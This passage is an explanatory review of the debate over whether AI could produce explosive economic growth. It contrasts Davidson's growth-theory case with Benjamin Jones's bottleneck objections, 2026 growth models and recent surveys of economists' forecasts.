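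Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Britain had steam engines in the eighteenth century, but the gains came only after 1830. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, explains that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to affect the total, and that the full benefits required broad reorganisation. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the economic historian Anton Howes similarly argued that an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Farming and manufacturing have since become so productive that they are now small parts of the economy, and even spectacular improvements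 in them hardly affect overall growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, class AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though they were transformative. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They don't treat this bottleneck as permanent, and want researchers to ask whether simulated testing or different regulation could shorten the trials.

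Garfinkel's chapter also considers the possibility that AI will eventually replace human labour in most domains. That would make it a "revolutionary technology", most comparable to the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Electricity and computers are a weaker guide to that case because they changed what workers did but still needed workers. Much of the delay in their economic effects came from people learning new jobs and managers redesigning factories and offices around the new technology. AI that could do most of that work itself might remove part of the delay, but not the part caused by clinical trials, laws and political resistance. Whether AI can do that work is still disputed. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI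 research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

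## Growth theory: Davidson's case for explosive growth and economists' objections

Economists can't tell from the historical record when growth might next speed up, but they can use growth theory to work out what would happen if AI replaced most human labour. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimates a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth, and multiplies the two. "Sufficiently advanced" means AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use.

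The 30% now looks low. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. If the chance of getting such AI in time were 80%, and nothing else changed, Davidson's total probability of explosive growth would be more than a quarter. Most economists, however, expect much less growth from very capable AI than Davidson does.

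Davidson reports some of the evidence against his view. In the most comprehensive recent survey of long-run growth forecasts he could find, the experts' mean estimate was that income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. The organisers had shown them twentieth-century growth rates and nothing about the longer acceleration in growth or advanced AI, and did not ask about outcomes the experts considered less than 10% likely.

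### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

One of Davidson's arguments is the ideas feedback loop, with AI systems taking the place of extra people. Another uses the models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century. In those models, capital can't keep growth going by itself. If a country keeps handing out laptops, at some point nobody is left to use them, and further laptops add nothing. AI that replaced the user as well as the laptop would remove this limit. In the extreme case, capital does all the work:

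output = A × K

K is the stock of capital, including AI systems and robots, and A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose people reinvest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by s × A × K − d × K, and dividing by K gives:

growth rate = s × A − d

If s is 25%, A is one third and d is 5%, the economy grows 3.3% a year, so replacing every worker is not enough for explosive growth. Growth reaches 30% only once A has risen 4.2-fold, to 1.4, when a machine produces its own cost in under nine months instead of three years. If A improved by 2% a year, that would take about seventy years. It would happen sooner if people reinvested half of output, because A would then need to rise only 2.1-fold.

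For explosive growth to come quickly, A has to rise quickly, and AI that does research could make that happen. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind. As Karger and colleagues summarise them, growth can become hyperbolic if AI automates both production and research. Ideas get harder to find, but Davidson replies that these models already account for this. He argues that the number of AI researchers would grow with output and that, with realistic numbers, this would outweigh the increasing difficulty.

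Davidson had also expected growth theory to give better reasons for the steady trend. In most models, growth stays exponential only if some quantity has exactly the right value. If it is slightly higher, growth accelerates towards infinite output, and if it is slightly lower, growth dies away. He thinks it about 75% likely that growth held steady because the number of researchers grew exponentially along with the population. This is why he takes seriously the possibility that growth will stagnate if advanced AI doesn't arrive.

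Davidson's remaining argument is for people who distrust all these models. He argues that growth rates have risen enormously before, that nobody fully understands why, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise. This is a good reason not to put the chance near zero, but it doesn't support any particular probability.

### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, who had written about AI and bottlenecks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed the report and found it balanced, but he thought 30% growth very unlikely.

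Davidson argued that growth has already risen tenfold once, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones objected that the multiple depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows. If it was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History reliably shows only a gain of about three percentage points, whereas going from 3% to 30% would be a gain of 27. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but he imagined two economists debating the same question in 1600. One says that 3% growth is impossible because growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 points. That economist turns out to be wrong. The example shows that past gains don't limit future ones, but it doesn't make another gain likely, so the case for one still depends on what AI can do.

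Jones also calculated that with 30% growth, income would double about every two and a half years and be roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years (exactly 30% a year gives about 700). American income per person is now about 100 times what people need to survive, so those 25 years would have to contain ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson answered that for most of history better technology supported more people instead of richer ones, so income understates past progress. He would compare ten years at 30% with the last hundred years at 3%. Jones accepted the point but said a lot depends on how long the growth lasts. A century of it would make people 250 billion times richer, while a decade seemed "more plausible" to him. Their views are therefore closer than their first exchange suggests, since growth doesn't have to last a century to count as explosive.

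Even a decade of such growth would require replacing much equipment. Jones pointed out that air travel replaced stables and coach drivers with airports and pilots, and that something far better than aircraft would make those obsolete too. The owners and workers who stood to lose would try to block it. Governments already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates, and most people live in countries that don't fully use existing technology.

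Davidson thought a lot of growth could come without new infrastructure. World income averages about $10,000 per person, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to $1 million would be a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30%. AI could supply expert medical advice, teaching and business advice in any quantity, with a human professional signing off where the law required it. Jones replied that this was a separate argument about poor countries catching up, and that AI doesn't obviously cure the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that hold them back. Davidson thought a shortage of skills also held them back, because skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries there.

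Davidson argued that political resistance would not prevent explosive growth if even one country allowed it, because others would copy that country or its economy would come to dominate the world's. This is reasonable if the country can get all the chips, energy and materials it needs. But if it depends on imports from countries that have held back, their slower growth may limit its own.

### How much a bottleneck limits growth

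Jones's main objection was that growth depends on whatever improves slowly. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but corn is now so cheap that such productivity hardly affects GDP. Spending shifts towards things that are still expensive, which economists call the Baumol effect. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse.

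How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When it is above 1, enough of one thing can replace the other completely. When it is below 1, the economy needs some of both. Suppose 90% of the economy, measured by spending, improves while the other 10% goes on producing the same amount. With an elasticity of 0.5, and today's output set at 1:

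output = 1 / (0.9 / x + 0.1)

Here x is the improving part's output as a multiple of its present output. Total output rises 5.3-fold if x is 10 and 9.2-fold if x is 100, but it can't rise more than tenfold, however large x gets.

A tenfold rise still allows almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. But that rate gets harder to sustain each year, because the improving part makes up a shrinking share of total spending. That part would have to grow by about a third in the first year and about 160% in the eighth.

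Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the limit, which produces these results:

| Elasticity | A third of the economy improves without limit | Half improves | 90% improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.67 | 2.3-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |

Small differences in the elasticity of substitution between tasks greatly change the predicted rise in income. Benjamin Jones told Davidson that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds, which he understood to be standard, and got a fourfold increase. Jones's figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37. The formula assumes that the rest of the economy produces no more than before, so output could rise further if people who lost their jobs to AI took jobs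 there.

Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI only provided services, but thought AI might then provide new things that people value, such as much longer lives. In his report, he gave less than a 50% chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, and admitted he had spent very little time on the question.

### Two growth models from 2026

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call slow tasks "weak links" and use an elasticity of 0.3. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so they calculate that infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise output by at most 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 or lower. Infinite productivity in cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%.

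*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion about software. In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads fast enough.

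The results differ partly because Jones and Tonetti's 2% covers only what software does now, with the rest of the economy unchanged, and leaves out anything that better software might help people or machines invent. When Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research too, growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth.

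In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, however, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Explosive growth in this model therefore depends on automating the last tasks. The fast scenario also starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate, a problem it shares with Roodman's curve.

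The slow scenario also depends on a measurement of automation that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that figure drops to 0.1 if ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues instead that automation will come sooner than even the fast scenario assumes, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

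### AI in research

Both models depend on how much research AI can do. In his review, Benjamin Jones didn't think machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, and he expected that doing so would require a different kind of AI. AI has since advanced well beyond what he saw. Davidson and colleagues report that AI labs increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. Jones and Tonetti cite AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, as a specialised model that automates part of the research process.

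Jones's other concern was that experiments could limit how fast AI advances science. Many theories can fit the same facts, so science needs new data. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait a long time for the result. More capable AI might choose better experiments, but many would still take time, as clinical trials do.

Software researchers may face this problem less because they can test many of their ideas by running code, while a chemist or an engineer usually has to build something. This is a reason to expect AI research to speed up well before the rest of science, and not to assume that progress in software will spread quickly to other fields.

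### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, searched American economic data for signs that explosive growth was approaching. His reasoning starts from the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs. Computing costs fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but even free computing would eventually stop mattering to growth if information can't easily replace labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that products whose prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending, as the Baumol effect predicts. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". But he also thought productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do everything people can, so he and Davidson disagree less about what such computers would do to growth than about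 how close they are.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates Nordhaus's indicators every month, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. As of July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", though some of the figures have moved in the expected direction. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, but he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, still far from the 100% that full automation implies.

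Davidson accepted in 2021 that the lack of such signs made explosive growth unlikely within about twenty years, but thought it was weak evidence about later decades. Twenty years may be too long if a newer simulation by Davidson and colleagues is right, because a singularity could then follow the automation of software research within six years, leaving little time for warning signs to appear in the statistics.

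### What economists expect now

Few economists doubt that AI will help growth, but they disagree about how much. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll, 46% of the American panel agreed that AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over ten years, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists to forecast American GDP growth. Their median forecast was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. The researchers also asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and their median growth forecast under it for the late 2040s was 3.5%, with a range from 1% to 7%. People who worked in AI companies or AI policy expected 5.3%.

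This survey avoids some of the faults Davidson found in the older one, since it described advanced AI in detail and asked about unlikely outcomes. The economists' high estimate was still far below 30%. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages. However, in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks, and in Jones and Tonetti's model it matters a great deal whether AI can do the rest.

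Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to economists' belief in weak links. Growth forecasts that assume rapid AI progress may be rising somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. That survey used a different panel and covered more countries, so experts may not have changed their minds. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, are much further from the economists' median, giving roughly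 even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.
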